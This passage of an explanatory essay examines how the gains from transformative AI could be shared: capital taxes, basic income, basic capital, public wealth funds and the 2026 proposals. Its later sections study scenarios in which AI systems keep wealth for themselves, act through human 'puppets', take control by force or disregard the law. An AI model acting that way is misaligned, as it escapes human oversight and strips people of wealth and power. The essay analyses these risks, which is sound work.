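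Today's company taxes could be a starting point, but they would have to be broader. Companies can usually deduct interest and the falling value of their equipment, which exempts much of the normal return. An AI company that reinvested its whole surplus might report very little profit, so a harvesting tax would have to count everything the company accumulated.

The model assumes that the AI system pays what it owes and doesn't change its behaviour to avoid the tax, which is a strong assumption about a system that owns the entire economy. The rule may be more useful for human-aligned TAI. Korinek and Lockwood point out that a nonprofit running such a system for humanity's benefit would follow the same rule without any tax, giving people 4% of its resources each year and reinvesting the rest.

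### How large a payment AI could fund

Nayebi asks when AI could pay for a transfer worth 11% of GDP, which in the United States would give each adult about $12,000 a year. The condition is:

$$\Theta\,(1-c)\,R \ge b$$

Here $b$ is the payment as a share of GDP, and $R$ is the share of GDP that goes to capital from automated work. Public capture, $\Theta$, is the fraction of that capital income the government obtains through taxes or public ownership. The fraction lost to operating and compliance costs, such as computing, energy and safety work, is $c$, which Nayebi puts at 60%. The model then gives how productive AI would have to be at the tasks it can automate, compared with today's automation, for $R$ to be large enough to fund the payment.

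At the current American capture rate of about 15%, AI would have to be 5.6 times as productive. If the government captured 33%, the figure would fall to about 3.2, with a range of 2.4 to 4.4 under other assumptions about costs and about how easily machines replace labour. Further increases in capture would help less and less. The last column of this table follows from dividing the payment by $\Theta(1-c)$:

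| Payment, as a share of GDP | Public capture | AI productivity needed | Capital income needed, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 14.5% | 5.6 times today's | 190% |
| 11% | 33% | 3.2 times | 83% |
| 5% | 14.5% | 3.3 times | 86% |
| 5% | 33% | 1.9 times | 38% |

The top row is impossible because capital can't earn more than the economy's total income. At the current capture rate and a cost of 60%, the government would get 5.8% of capital income, which is at most 5.8% of GDP even if capital earned everything. No improvement in AI could therefore fund the 11% payment unless costs fell or the government captured a larger share. Nayebi presents 5.6 as a threshold that capable enough AI could cross, which makes the current system look better than it is.

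The productivity figures in the other rows are also hard to interpret. In Nayebi's production function, raising AI's productivity increases capital's share of income but reduces total output if the amounts of capital and labour stay the same, which is odd for a measure of capability. The condition itself is more useful than the thresholds because it shows that $\Theta(1-c)$ caps the payment however good AI becomes. Raising capture to 33% would lift this cap from 5.8% to 13.2% of GDP.

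The ceiling may be too low in one respect, because a government could also tax the income that AI companies' suppliers earn. An AI company's costs are mostly other people's income, and under TAI much of that would go to the owners of chip factories and power stations. In the ten-person economy, a 30% tax on all capital income would fund payments worth 28.5% of output. If the government could not tax 60% of capital income, the same tax would fund payments worth 11.4%.

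Capture also means what the government actually collects. Nayebi warns that a higher tax rate might not increase capture if companies invested less, moved their profits abroad or won new subsidies in return.

### What basic-income trials can show

Governments and researchers have tested basic incomes on a small scale. Growiec and colleagues write that these tests, including a randomised trial in Germany and an experiment in Finland, improved people's well-being and financial security and did little to reduce how much they worked. They add that no country has yet made a universal basic income permanent.

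This is some evidence against the fear that unconditional payments would leave people unable to manage their lives. It is much weaker evidence about how a UBI would work under TAI. People in a trial usually know that the payments will end, so giving up a job would be risky. Their neighbours still work, and they could find work themselves. The money comes from outside the group, so a trial can't test the effects of the taxes needed to fund a national programme, or whether rents would rise if everybody had more to spend. The most reassuring result, that people keep working, would hardly matter if there were almost no paid work.

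A permanent payment would also have to grow with the economy. If the payment of 28.5 in the ten-person economy stayed fixed while output grew tenfold again, its value would fall from 28.5% of the average income to less than 3%. Growiec and colleagues therefore recommend tying a UBI to total capital income, so that it rises as income from the machines grows.

Another choice is whether people should have to work to receive the money. Korinek and Lockwood report earlier research by Korinek and Megan Juelfs, which found that such a condition makes sense only if work has benefits that people overlook when deciding whether to work. For example, work might make society more stable or give people's days a structure they don't realise they need. Otherwise, people are better off receiving the same payment whether or not they work.

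## Giving everyone a share of the capital

A 30% tax on capital income still leaves one person owning every machine in the ten-person economy. The government could instead give people part of the machines. If each of the ten, including the owner, received 3% of the capital, each would get 28.5 of the 950 it earns. A worker, who also earns a wage of 5, would have 33.5. The owner, who earns the same wage and would keep the other 70% of the capital, would have 698.5. These are the same incomes that the tax produces when the government shares out the revenue equally.

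Growiec and colleagues find the same match in their model, so premise 5 holds for ownership as well as for taxes. Any argument for preferring ownership must therefore be based on something other than this first division of income.

### Where the shares would come from

Universal basic capital (UBC) gives each person their own share of capital. With a public wealth fund, the state holds the capital and pays the returns to citizens or spends them on public services. Under a windfall clause, a company promises to share its profits if they become extremely large.

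How much any of these redistributes depends on how it gets its assets. Suppose the government buys 30% of the machines from the owner at a fair price. The owner now has cash instead of machines and is no poorer. Any redistribution comes from the tax that raised the cash, or from luck if the machines later earn more than expected.

Some schemes therefore take shares without paying for them. Growiec and colleagues describe a 2025 proposal by M. B. Garman, an emeritus academic at Berkeley, to make large firms transfer part of their market value to a public fund, which would issue equal "supershares" to everyone. Gardels's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* reports that Sam Altman has suggested taxing companies above a certain size at 2.5% of their market value each year, payable in shares. A fund that kept all these shares would own half of each company after about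 27 years.

Korinek and Lockwood describe windfall clauses as voluntary. If the owner's company had promised to give away 30% of any profit above 100, it would have owed nothing before automation, when its profit was 40, and 255 afterwards, or 25.5 per person. A promise like this is easy to make early, when huge profits seem unlikely. But a company that became this rich would have a strong reason to try to get out of it, and rivals that never signed would owe nothing.

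### How a stake differs from a tax

The incomes match only if the company pays out all its profit. The tax takes 30% of profit in any case, but shareholders get cash only when the company pays a dividend. Suppose the owner prefers to reinvest 700 of the 950, as in the earlier comparison of taxes:

| | Each worker can spend | The owner can spend | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% tax, shared equally | 33.5 | 186.5 | 512 |
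| 3% stake for everyone | 12.5 | 187.5 | 700 |

The stakes now have the same effect as the 43% consumption tax, because neither takes any of the money the company reinvests. The workers get something in return for waiting, since each owns 3% of the new machines, worth 21. But they didn't choose to wait, because the owner has 73% of the votes and decides how much the company pays out.

Stakes work better than a tax if the company moves abroad. Trammell and Ho (2026) point out in *Controlling the capital after AGI* that the government might then collect no tax, but shareholders would still be entitled to their dividends. Growiec and colleagues also suggest, more speculatively, that owners have less reason to hide income or shift capital abroad under UBC. But the owner could still found a second company overseas and give it all the new business.

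Both policies expose people to losses. If profit fell to 300 and the company paid it all out, either policy would give each person 9 instead of 28.5. But a government can promise a fixed basic income and borrow when profits fall, which a company doesn't do for its shareholders.

Growiec and colleagues see an advantage of UBC in that the stakes grow automatically with the capital stock, whereas a basic income grows only if the law ties it to capital income, and they expect owners to lobby against such a law. The stakes do grow automatically when the company builds machines with its own profits. But if the company paid out all its profits and the owner used the money to build a second company of the same size, the stakes would still pay each worker 28.5, while a 30% tax on both companies would pay each worker 57.

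To keep up as new companies form, a UBC scheme would have to claim part of each one, and founders would come to expect this. Investors who need 5 a year from a data centre that costs 100 would build it if it earned 6, but not if they had to give up half and were left with 3. Korinek and Lockwood argue that equity schemes can avoid the harm that capital taxes do to investment. Their argument is convincing for shares that a government buys or that companies donate, but less so for shares that the government repeatedly takes.

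### Why people could not sell their stakes

According to Growiec and colleagues, people must not be able to transfer their stakes or accumulate other people's, or UBC would stop reducing inequality. A worker might well sell a stake to pay for an operation. If all nine workers sold their stakes to the owner and spent the money, each worker's income would return to 5 and the owner's to 955.

A ban on selling has drawbacks for the people it protects. They couldn't use their stakes to buy a house or start a business, and banks wouldn't lend against something they couldn't seize. Someone with a year to live would get only one more year's income from an asset that might pay out for decades. If people can't accumulate stakes, they presumably can't inherit them either, so each stake would end when its holder died and every newborn would need a new one. If an eleventh person joined the economy and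 the stakes still totaled 30%, each would shrink from 3% to about 2.7%.

A basic income might need similar protection. Trammell and Ho mention that a government could restrict borrowing against future payments, as the United States already does with Social Security. A stake that nobody can sell is therefore quite like a basic income that comes with a vote, so the value of that vote matters.

### How much control citizens would get

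Trammell and Ho rank schemes by how much control they give citizens over the capital itself. They write about artificial general intelligence combined with full robotics, which is close to TAI. From least control to most, their order is:

| Scheme | What citizens control |
|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Nothing, since they depend on gifts from the owners |
| Universal basic income | Their votes for the politicians who tax and regulate companies |
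| Public wealth fund | The same, and indirectly the state's votes as a shareholder |
| Universal basic capital | Their own votes as shareholders |
| Universal basic capital with kill switches | Particular machines, which each holder can redirect, shut down or destroy |

They include kill switches to show how far the idea could go, and warn that badly designed ones would be immensely risky.

They also admit that control can't be measured on a single scale. Nine workers with 3% each might never agree on how to vote, while a fund holding 30% could vote as a block. An active, democratically run fund might therefore give citizens more influence than scattered individual stakes. Non-voting shares would give people no say in the company.

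If control over capital is worth having, people could buy it with their basic income. Trammell and Ho give three possible reasons for the state to provide it anyway. People may save too little or invest badly, partly because they are used to living on wages. Concentrated ownership may harm everyone else, for example if the richest people used fleets of autonomous drones to gain political power. And managing capital may be cheaper on a large scale, especially if only large investors can buy into private companies.

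The first reason is fairly weak if the basic income is secure, since a person who saves nothing still gets the next payment. The second is stronger. One worker's 3% barely limits the owner's power, so each worker has little reason to keep it, even if all nine would be safer if everyone did. This is also a better argument for the ban on selling than the worry that people would waste the money. The third reason supports a public fund more than individual stakes. Much of the argument for ownership also depends on whether shareholders' votes would still count once nobody needs human workers.

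### Insurance against not knowing how far AI will go

Korinek and Lockwood argue for equity mainly because nobody knows when AI will transform the economy, or how thoroughly. Returns on shares adjust automatically, staying modest if AI stalls and growing large if it takes over most work, which is when wages and the taxes on them shrink.

Suppose that before automation, when capital earned 40 and wages came to 60, the government could either tax wages at 30% or hold 30% of the capital:

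| | If AI stalls | If AI does almost all the work |
|---|---|---|
| 30% of wages | 18 | 15 |
| 30% of capital income | 12 | 285 |

A government that already taxes wages would be well protected against a shift of income from wages to capital if it also owned capital. But this protection is cheap only if the government buys before the risk is obvious, and share prices already reflect some of what investors hope AI will do. A government that bought shares in Anthropic at its first-day value of about $1.75 trillion would be paying for considerable success in advance, and could lose money if AI fell short of investors' hopes.

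Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* sets out a framework for the United States that would give individuals stakes in capital well before it turns to public funds. At 5% unemployment, it proposes opening existing capital accounts to more people and widening what the accounts can hold. They can now hold only index funds, not stakes in AI companies. It mentions sovereign wealth funds only for unprecedented unemployment. By then AI shares might be extremely expensive, and a government that had waited to start a fund would probably have to tax the shares' owners instead of buying in.

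### Alaska's and Norway's funds

Alaska's fund, founded 50 years ago with oil revenue, pays residents directly. It holds over $89 billion, according to Sanders's summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. It paid each Alaskan $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025. Anyone who relied on the payment would have lost 70% of it in three years.

Norway set up its fund in 1990, also with oil money. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, values the fund at well over $2 trillion, or more than $390,000 per citizen. It invests in thousands of companies around the world and owns more than 2% of all European shares. Norway uses the money for public services, so Trammell and Ho consider it closer to a system of free basic services than to a cash dividend.

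These funds show that a state can own shares for decades and use the returns for its citizens. But both started with income from a natural resource, so neither government had to seize half of any company. The US government runs a deficit, and Zuckerman notes that economists on the left and right have warned it would have to borrow to build a fund. Norway's fund also spreads its money widely, so it offers little guidance on what would happen if a government owned half of a few companies and used its votes to change what they did.

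### The proposals of 2026

None of the main proposals had become law by early December 2026, and most were still rough ideas.

In April, OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. In the passage Gardels quotes, the fund could invest in AI companies and the businesses that use their products, and pay the returns directly to citizens. OpenAI left open where the first assets would come from. Its *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls the ideas "early and exploratory", and in a June update the company reported receiving more than 400 responses. *Silicon Valley Socialism* (Cameron, 2026) cites a July report that OpenAI had suggested that it and other large AI companies each give the government 5% of their shares. It also cites a later report that Altman had privately denied any such plan.

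Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives ownership much less attention. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he suggests that if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour, governments could fund a basic income by taxing relevant companies or raising the capital gains tax. On ownership, he adds only that "universal capital accounts offer another vehicle".

The most detailed proposal is Senator Bernie Sanders's U.S. Senate bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. Any company with more than $200 million in yearly receipts from AI services, data centres, computing hardware or advanced robotics would have to issue new shares until the Treasury held half of every class. The company would owe the Treasury more shares whenever it issued others later, including to its own staff, so it couldn't dilute the public's half. The fund could pay out 5% of its average market value each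 year, as direct payments or for purposes such as health care and housing. Companies with other lines of business would have to split off their AI operations.

A seven-person commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the shares. With exactly half the votes, it could block a decision but couldn't force one through against united private shareholders. Senator Bernie Sanders's office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could at first pay everyone more than $1,000 a year. That implies about $20,000 of assets per person, roughly a twentieth of Norway's figure. Sanders's office adds that if the companies lost value, they would bear the losses, not the government. The government couldn't lose money it had never invested, but the dividend would halve if share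 prices did.

Sanders introduced the bill on June 18, and it went to the Finance Committee the same day. In August, BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) still listed one sponsor and no further action. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) judged the bill unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. Democrats won both houses in November, but unfinished bills lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, so Sanders would have to introduce it again.

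President Trump has shown interest but hasn't settled on a plan. Fortune (2026) reported that in June he talked about AI companies "giving back something to the public". His administration has already taken stakes in Intel, US Steel and other companies, as many as thirty by Cameron's account. Asked in October about a national share in AI companies, he replied, "I might. Maybe I could do that."

In *A Piece of the Machine*, the British member of parliament Liam Byrne (2026) proposes a National AI Dividend Fund. It would take a share of the gains when public money, infrastructure, data or other scarce assets help a private company create value. For instance, data centres urgently need grid connections, and Byrne says some companies, such as Microsoft, have been offered dates as late as 2033. A government that found a company a faster connection could ask for shares in return. The government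 would then collect part of the rent on something scarce, and a company that thought the price too high could refuse. The fund would raise much less than Sanders's levy, and in August it was still one politician's suggestion.

### Money or control

Polls suggest that many Americans like the idea of a public stake, but critics doubt that Sanders's fund could provide both the promised dividends and the promised control. Cameron argues that a government can use its shares to influence companies or sell them to pay for benefits, but can't keep doing both. Technology companies reinvest most of their profits, and Cameron estimates that the promised 5% is about ten times the dividends they usually pay. At 0.5%, each American would get about $100 a year instead of $1,000.

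The fund could press for higher dividends, but private shareholders hold the other half of the shares and would receive the same amount. To send the fund $350 billion a year, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion that they could otherwise spend on research and data centres. Alternatively, the fund could sell 5% of its shares every year. If share prices rose fast enough, its total value would hold steady, but its share of the votes would fall from half to about 30% after ten years, so it would be gradually trading control for income.

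Cameron also doubts the $7 trillion estimate, because investors would pay less for companies after the government had taken half of them with the stated aim of being able to slow AI down. This is a good reason to expect a smaller dividend, but a smaller dividend could be well worth it if slowing AI prevented a disaster. Cameron instead proposes regulating the companies directly, which wouldn't require the government to own them.

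### The state as owner and regulator

A government that owns half of an AI company bears half of what a safety rule costs the company, so it has a reason to regulate gently. It also gains if the company's rivals fail. To limit this conflict of interest, Sanders's bill would let the commission's representatives on company boards put worker welfare and public safety ahead of profit, require the commission to publish its votes, and bar it from coordinating competing companies. But Congress would still face the conflict, because it would both write the laws on AI and decide how to spend the dividends.

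Taxes create a similar temptation. A government that taxes profits at 50% also loses 5 when a rule costs a company 10. But a profit tax also applies to rivals and to companies in other industries, so the state depends less on the success of a few firms.

A state that buys shares can also pay too much. Zuckerman points out that OpenAI and Anthropic have struggled to make a profit while spending enormous sums on computers and power. Buying their shares with borrowed money could leave the public with debt and shares worth little. A fund can reduce this risk by buying slowly and across many industries, or avoid it by accepting shares in place of tax.

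Zuckerman suspects that AI companies want to donate shares to the government because, as a shareholder, it might shield them from regulation and Chinese competition. Suppose a company worth 100 gives the government 5% of its shares, and the government then keeps out rivals, which raises the company's value to 120. The original owners now hold 95% of 120, or 114, so the gift has made them richer, at the expense of customers who pay higher prices.

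Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026) reports that many readers of OpenAI's paper questioned the company's motives. The proposal could still benefit the public, depending on its terms. If the law took the same percentage from every large AI company, no single company could offer its shares in exchange for favours. It would also help if the fund owned many of the businesses that buy AI, as OpenAI suggests, because they lose when AI companies face little competition and charge more. But a fund that spreads its money more widely has less say in what any one AI company does.

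## Whether sharing would last once labour is no longer needed

Taxes, payments and public stakes all need a government that keeps enforcing them. A common objection to every distributive institution is that ordinary people owe much of their political power to their labour, and would lose that power under TAI. In the ten-person economy, the nine workers can outvote the owner on a 30% tax on capital income, but the owner controls the machines that do all the work, perhaps including police work, and could ignore the vote.

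### Workers, taxpayers and soldiers

The argument has two premises:

1. Governments and rich people have shared income and power partly because they needed ordinary people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and partly because they feared strikes and revolts.
2. Under TAI, machines do the work, produce the taxable income and fight the wars.

**Conclusion:** sharing lasts only as long as the people who control the machines choose to continue it.

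Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that a government's incentive to help people depends on what it gains from doing so. A government that taxes wages has a reason to build schools, because educated workers earn more and pay more tax. If AI companies paid nearly all the tax, educating people would bring in almost no revenue. They call this loss of incentive the intelligence curse, after the "resource curse" of countries that have plenty of oil or minerals but whose people stay poor.

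*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies similar reasoning to soldiers and police, who can refuse orders and may turn against a government that harms the people they come from. Automated forces would weaken both checks. The paper's title refers to people losing influence, even without an AI rebellion, as companies and governments keep replacing them with machines because their competitors do.

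Redistribution could make people more dependent on the government. After the 30% tax, each worker in the ten-person economy has 33.5, of which 28.5, or 85%, comes from the government. Kulveit and colleagues point out that such a government has economic leverage over its citizens, whereas it used to depend on their taxes.

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) argues that advanced economies built their welfare states to prevent revolution after industrialisation destroyed older ways of life. If so, elites who no longer feared or needed the public would have little reason to support a UBI. Carvalho presents this as part of an unlikely but catastrophic scenario. *The benevolence of the butcher*, a 2023 blog post, takes its title from Adam Smith's remark that we owe our dinner to the butcher's self-interest, not his kindness. The post argues that a UBI paid for by AI's owners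 would depend on their kindness, and that strikes would not help because "you can't withdraw labour no one wants".

The first premise gives only part of the explanation for sharing, since Drago and Laine also credit moral change since the Enlightenment and greater wealth. AI would add to that wealth, so paying a fixed minimum income would require less generosity. The argument therefore shows that one reason for sharing would disappear, but not that sharing would end.

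### What happens in countries that live on oil

Rentier states, which live largely on income from natural resources, offer a partial test because their governments depend less on taxing people's work. Drago and Laine contrast Norway with the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC). Norway gets about 30% of its state revenue from oil and has one of the world's highest standards of living. The DRC gets about a third of its revenue from mining, and an estimated 73.5% of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024.

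These figures don't show that resource revenue causes neglect, since the two governments depend on it to a similar degree. A commenter in the online discussion of *The Intelligence Curse* objects that the countries differ in too many other ways. The authors reply by citing well-known research that attributes the resource curse to incentives, but that research doesn't strengthen the comparison.

Drago and Laine also quote a closer comparison by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Oman and Equatorial Guinea were both very poor in the 1970s, and each then spent decades under one autocrat. Both earned slightly more than $8,000 per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109.

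Eibl and Hertog think autocrats in resource-rich countries prefer to keep the money but build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt. Oman's example therefore suggests that people can get a share even from a ruler who doesn't need their taxes, if he fears them. Drago and Laine doubt this would work under TAI. AI surveillance could detect an uprising early, drones could defeat it, and a ruler who had given in could return to repression later.

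Norway's government shared its oil money without facing a revolt. By the time oil was found there, the country had been a stable democracy since 1905, with a capable civil service and little corruption. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. This is a reason to build strong institutions before TAI arrives. But Norway still gets most of its revenue from sources other than oil and needs human workers and soldiers, so it doesn't show that those institutions would survive if nobody needed its people.

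### Support for pensioners and disabled people

Trammell and Ho suggest that it may be too fatalistic to worry that sharing would end once labour is no longer needed. Nearly every developed country makes large transfers to people whose labour employers value little, including the elderly, the disabled and the destitute. Rich people also have a reason to enforce each other's taxes. If one of them evades tax, the others fund the courts that collect it. Each keeps paying because the others would enforce the tax against anyone who stopped.

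Suppose 100 owners each owe 3 a year, and a court imposes a fine of 10 on anyone who doesn't pay. Paying is in every owner's interest as long as the others keep funding the court. But if all 100 agreed to close it, each would save 3. Trammell and Ho acknowledge that a shock or a new bargain among the wealthy could end the arrangement. They also acknowledge that the same logic could in principle sustain purely voluntary gifts, which nobody proposes relying on. The ten-person economy has only one owner, so no other owner could enforce the tax. The arrangement should be safer when many people own capital and would find it hard to agree to abolish the tax.

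Pensioners are an imperfect comparison. Working voters expect to grow old, and many have parents who receive a pension, so by supporting pensioners they also protect themselves and their families. They might also need support if they became disabled or lost their jobs. Someone who owned every machine would have much less reason to expect to need a basic income.

People who are born too disabled to work are a better comparison, because no working voter can become one of them. Taxpayers support them anyway, which is evidence that compassion and a belief in equal rights can sustain transfers. But they are a small part of the population, and the state that supports them still depends on everybody else's work. Under TAI, nearly everyone would need support. The recipients would have an overwhelming majority of votes, so the payments would be very secure if votes still decided policy, but the objection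 is that they might not.

### Pressure from rivals, and the speed of change

Even a government that wanted to share might worry about falling behind other countries. Drago and Laine cite research on how weapons have shaped societies. Bronze was scarce, so a small elite in chariots could dominate the battlefield. Iron was plentiful enough to arm a large part of the population, and economic inequality fell after armies adopted it. Expensive robot armies could favour a small elite, as bronze did.

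How far sharing weakens a country depends on how the government pays for it. In the earlier comparison of taxes, a 30% capital tax reduced growth from 14% a year to about 10%. A rival that started with the same number of machines and didn't tax them would have about twice as many after 20 years. A consumption tax left investment unchanged, so the pressure to compete is a stronger argument against taxing investment than against sharing. In wartime, however, a rival could spend as much on weapons as another country spent on its people.

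Another commenter on *The Intelligence Curse* thinks AI-enabled coups, propaganda and lobbying are more urgent dangers than the slow effects of losing economic power. Drago and Laine reply that these slower effects can appear suddenly in a crisis, and that coups become easier once nobody needs the public's cooperation. If the commenter is right, controls on military AI may be more urgent than new tax rules, and a coup would also let its leaders abolish any tax they opposed.

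Gradual change could give people time to react. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they assume technological progress continues without interruption while people lose power. Voters who saw that they were losing power might interrupt that progress, for instance by electing a government that restricted automation. Kulveit and colleagues expect this to be difficult because companies would use their growing wealth to influence the government and public opinion.

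### When humans own the machines but AI runs them

Even if the public overcomes these obstacles and everyone owns an equal share of the machines, people could gradually lose control if AI systems make all the decisions. Something similar happened to Europe's landowning aristocrats, who owned most of the capital and controlled politics when the Industrial Revolution began. They understood farmland, but most of the new wealth came from factories and railways, and much of it went to newcomers.

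AI managers could similarly accumulate wealth that their human owners didn't know how to claim. Kulveit and colleagues think AI labour may be too fast, too extensive and too complex for people to oversee. If AI systems keep a fraction $\lambda$ of human-owned wealth each year and invest it as successfully as people do, the human share of all wealth after $t$ years is:

$$h_t = (1-\lambda)^t$$

If $\lambda$ is 1%, the human share falls to half in 69 years. If total wealth grows by 10% a year, people would still be about 360 times richer by then. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment: people may live well but direct less and less of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, people can't meet even their basic needs, perhaps because AI systems outbid them for land and energy.

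One reply is that fully aligned AI managers would keep nothing for themselves and would give their owners as much information and skill as any rival had. The aristocrats might have kept their position if they had commanded an equally large share of loyal industrialists and workers. In *Machine intelligence and capital accumulation*, Christiano (2014) expects that owners may eventually be able to design machine managers that share their values exactly.

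Alignment would keep wealth in human hands if aligned systems were as productive as unaligned ones and nobody took the machines by force. But it would have to be nearly perfect, since even a 1% annual loss would eventually shift most wealth to AI. It would also protect only people who owned something to begin with. If one person in a group of ten owned all the machines, an AI manager perfectly loyal to that owner would do nothing for the other nine.

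Ownership could also fail if the people who control the AI systems stop respecting other people's shares. *The benevolence of the butcher* calls shares "just pieces of paper" and suggests giving everyone part of a cryptographic key needed to command the AI. This would give people more direct control than shareholder votes, but the post offers no working design. Such a design should give real power to thousands or millions of people acting together without letting any single person bring the country to a halt.

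### When AI keeps the proceeds, or takes everything

Growiec and colleagues describe a dual economy in which AI systems accumulate capital alongside people. This could happen if managers voluntarily gave an AI control of the proceeds, because a company that gave its AI more freedom could win customers and earn more, or if the AI took control by force. The AI might hold property as a legal person, act through human "puppets" or operate illegally.

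If AI systems own a fraction $\zeta_K$ of the capital, and the government can tax only the rest, the payment to each of $N$ people is:

$$\text{payment} = \frac{\tau\,(1-\zeta_K)\,rK}{N}$$

In the ten-person economy, a 30% tax pays each person 28.5 when humans own all the capital, 14.25 when AI owns half and 2.85 when AI owns 90%. The human economy would not have to shrink in absolute terms as AI's share rises, because AI would own mostly new machines. The harvesting rule would let people share in that growth, but only if the AI systems paid the tax.

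Both economies would need energy, land and minerals. Growiec and colleagues suggest that conflict over these resources could lead to the takeover that their policy analysis sets aside. A ruler who lives off people's work has a selfish reason not to ruin them, but AI systems would have little such reason, because people would produce almost nothing that the systems needed. If the systems holding the machines ignored the law, redistributive policy would be irrelevant, whether it took the form of UBI or UBC.

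### Whether early fortunes would become permanent

If AI stays under human control, the opposite problem could arise, with the first owners keeping their position indefinitely. Christiano starts from a simple model in which whoever controls resources today also controls whatever those resources produce tomorrow. Patient investors would then keep their share of the world's wealth for a very long time. This clearly doesn't describe the past thousand years, and Christiano explains why the future could be different:

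| Why a fortune loses influence today | What machine intelligence could change |
|---|---|
| Owning 1% of all capital brings only about 0.3% of world output, because most income goes to wages | The owner of 1% of capital also owns about 1% of the machines that replace workers |
| Owners die and can't find successors who fully share their aims | A machine with exactly the same aims can manage the fortune indefinitely |
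| Each generation forms its own values | Owners can choose their machines' values |
| Governments tax or confiscate large fortunes | Machines might gain political representation and oppose redistribution |

A small calculation shows how much the division of income matters. Suppose everyone saves the same fraction of their income, total capital grows at a rate $g$, and capital earns a share $\pi_K$ of all income. A person who lives only on capital and owns a fraction $s_t$ of it this year will own the following fraction next year:

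$$s_{t+1} = s_t\,\frac{1+\pi_K g}{1+g}$$

If capital earns 30% of income and grows by 3% a year, the fraction of it owned by someone who lives off capital income halves in about 34 years, because workers' savings pay for most new capital. If capital earns all income, that fraction stays the same. If the rich also saved more and earned higher returns, as Trammell and Patel expect, their share of capital would grow.

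Drago and Laine give another reason to expect fixed positions. Rich investors today struggle to hire talented people because they are rare, hard to recognise and often more interested in art or science than in money. This gives outsiders with ability but no capital a chance to succeed. If AI systems outperformed the most talented people, anybody with enough money could run many copies of the best system, and outsiders would lose that chance.

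Christiano calls permanence "plausible though very far from certain". The case for it is weakest on politics, because governments might never give machines the vote, and a human majority could then keep taxing old fortunes. Permanence becomes much more likely if wealth also buys control of the government.

The argument can also support early redistribution. If the ten people each owned a tenth of the capital when TAI arrived, equal shares could last as long as unequal ones, provided everyone saved at the same rate and nobody sold. A public stake that was easy to create in the first year might be almost impossible to create later.

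### Redistribution depends on alignment, and alignment on the public's power

Redistribution needs AI systems that respect human decisions and obey the law even when their operator tells them not to. If the machines that police the ten-person economy obey only the owner, they are directly aligned with the owner but will still refuse to collect the tax.

Whether developers build such systems depends partly on who can make them do so. Carvalho worries that leading AI companies could pressure a country by cutting off access to essential applications. They would also have enormous sums for lobbying. In the ten-person economy after automation, 1% of the owner's income is 9.55, almost twice a worker's whole income. Kulveit and colleagues observe that AI companies already have a financial reason to resist some regulation, and that success would give them more money to do so.

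Owners would lose everything in an AI takeover too, so there is good reason to expect them to pay for some safety work, even if ownership is very concentrated. But they would gain far more than other people from moving quickly, while everyone would share the danger, so they might accept risks that the public wouldn't. They also have little reason to build systems that enforce taxes against them.

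Waiting to decide how to share the gains until engineers have solved alignment is risky, because the public may by then have lost the power to enforce its decision. Deciding how to share the gains first and leaving alignment for later would fail too, since an AI system that disregarded human law could cancel any tax or public stake. A law that required police and military AI to refuse illegal orders, including its owner's, would help with both problems. It would be easier to pass while governments still need human soldiers and taxpayers.

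## How the gains would be divided between countries

Suppose the ten people live in two countries, with the owner and one worker in the first and the other eight workers in the second. If the first country taxes the owner's capital income at 30% and shares the revenue equally among its own residents, each receives 142.5, which brings the worker there to 147.5. The eight workers abroad still have 5 each. A national dividend can therefore work as intended and still leave most people with little. Premise 1 is about humans in general, and most of them live in countries with few AI companies and not much computing power.

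### Where the computing power is

People in nearly 150 countries use AI, but the United States and China largely control the infrastructure behind it, according to GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t* (2026). Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together.

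A country's share of the gains would depend partly on where the machines are and who owns them. A government can most easily tax machines on its own territory, but the profit goes to shareholders, who may live elsewhere.

If income followed the location of compute, and each country divided its share equally among its people, each American would receive about 60 times as much as the average person elsewhere. The real ratio under TAI could well be lower, because robots and factories are also capital, and China already has many of both.

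### Why poor countries might stop catching up

For about 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest. Trammell and Patel explain that poor countries have plenty of workers but use their labour poorly. A company that opens a factory there can hire people who would otherwise produce little, so imported equipment and know-how quickly raise output. But a machine that needs no workers produces about as much in a rich country as in a poor one, so cheap labour no longer attracts investors. Trammell and Patel credit this point to a 2021 paper by Korinek and Stiglitz.

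They conclude that each country's income per person would stay roughly proportional to the capital per person it started with. If one country has 20 times as much capital per person as another, and both reinvest the same share of their income at the same return, the ratio will still be 20 to one after 50 years. Both countries could be far richer by then, so the conclusion doesn't imply that poor countries would get poorer.

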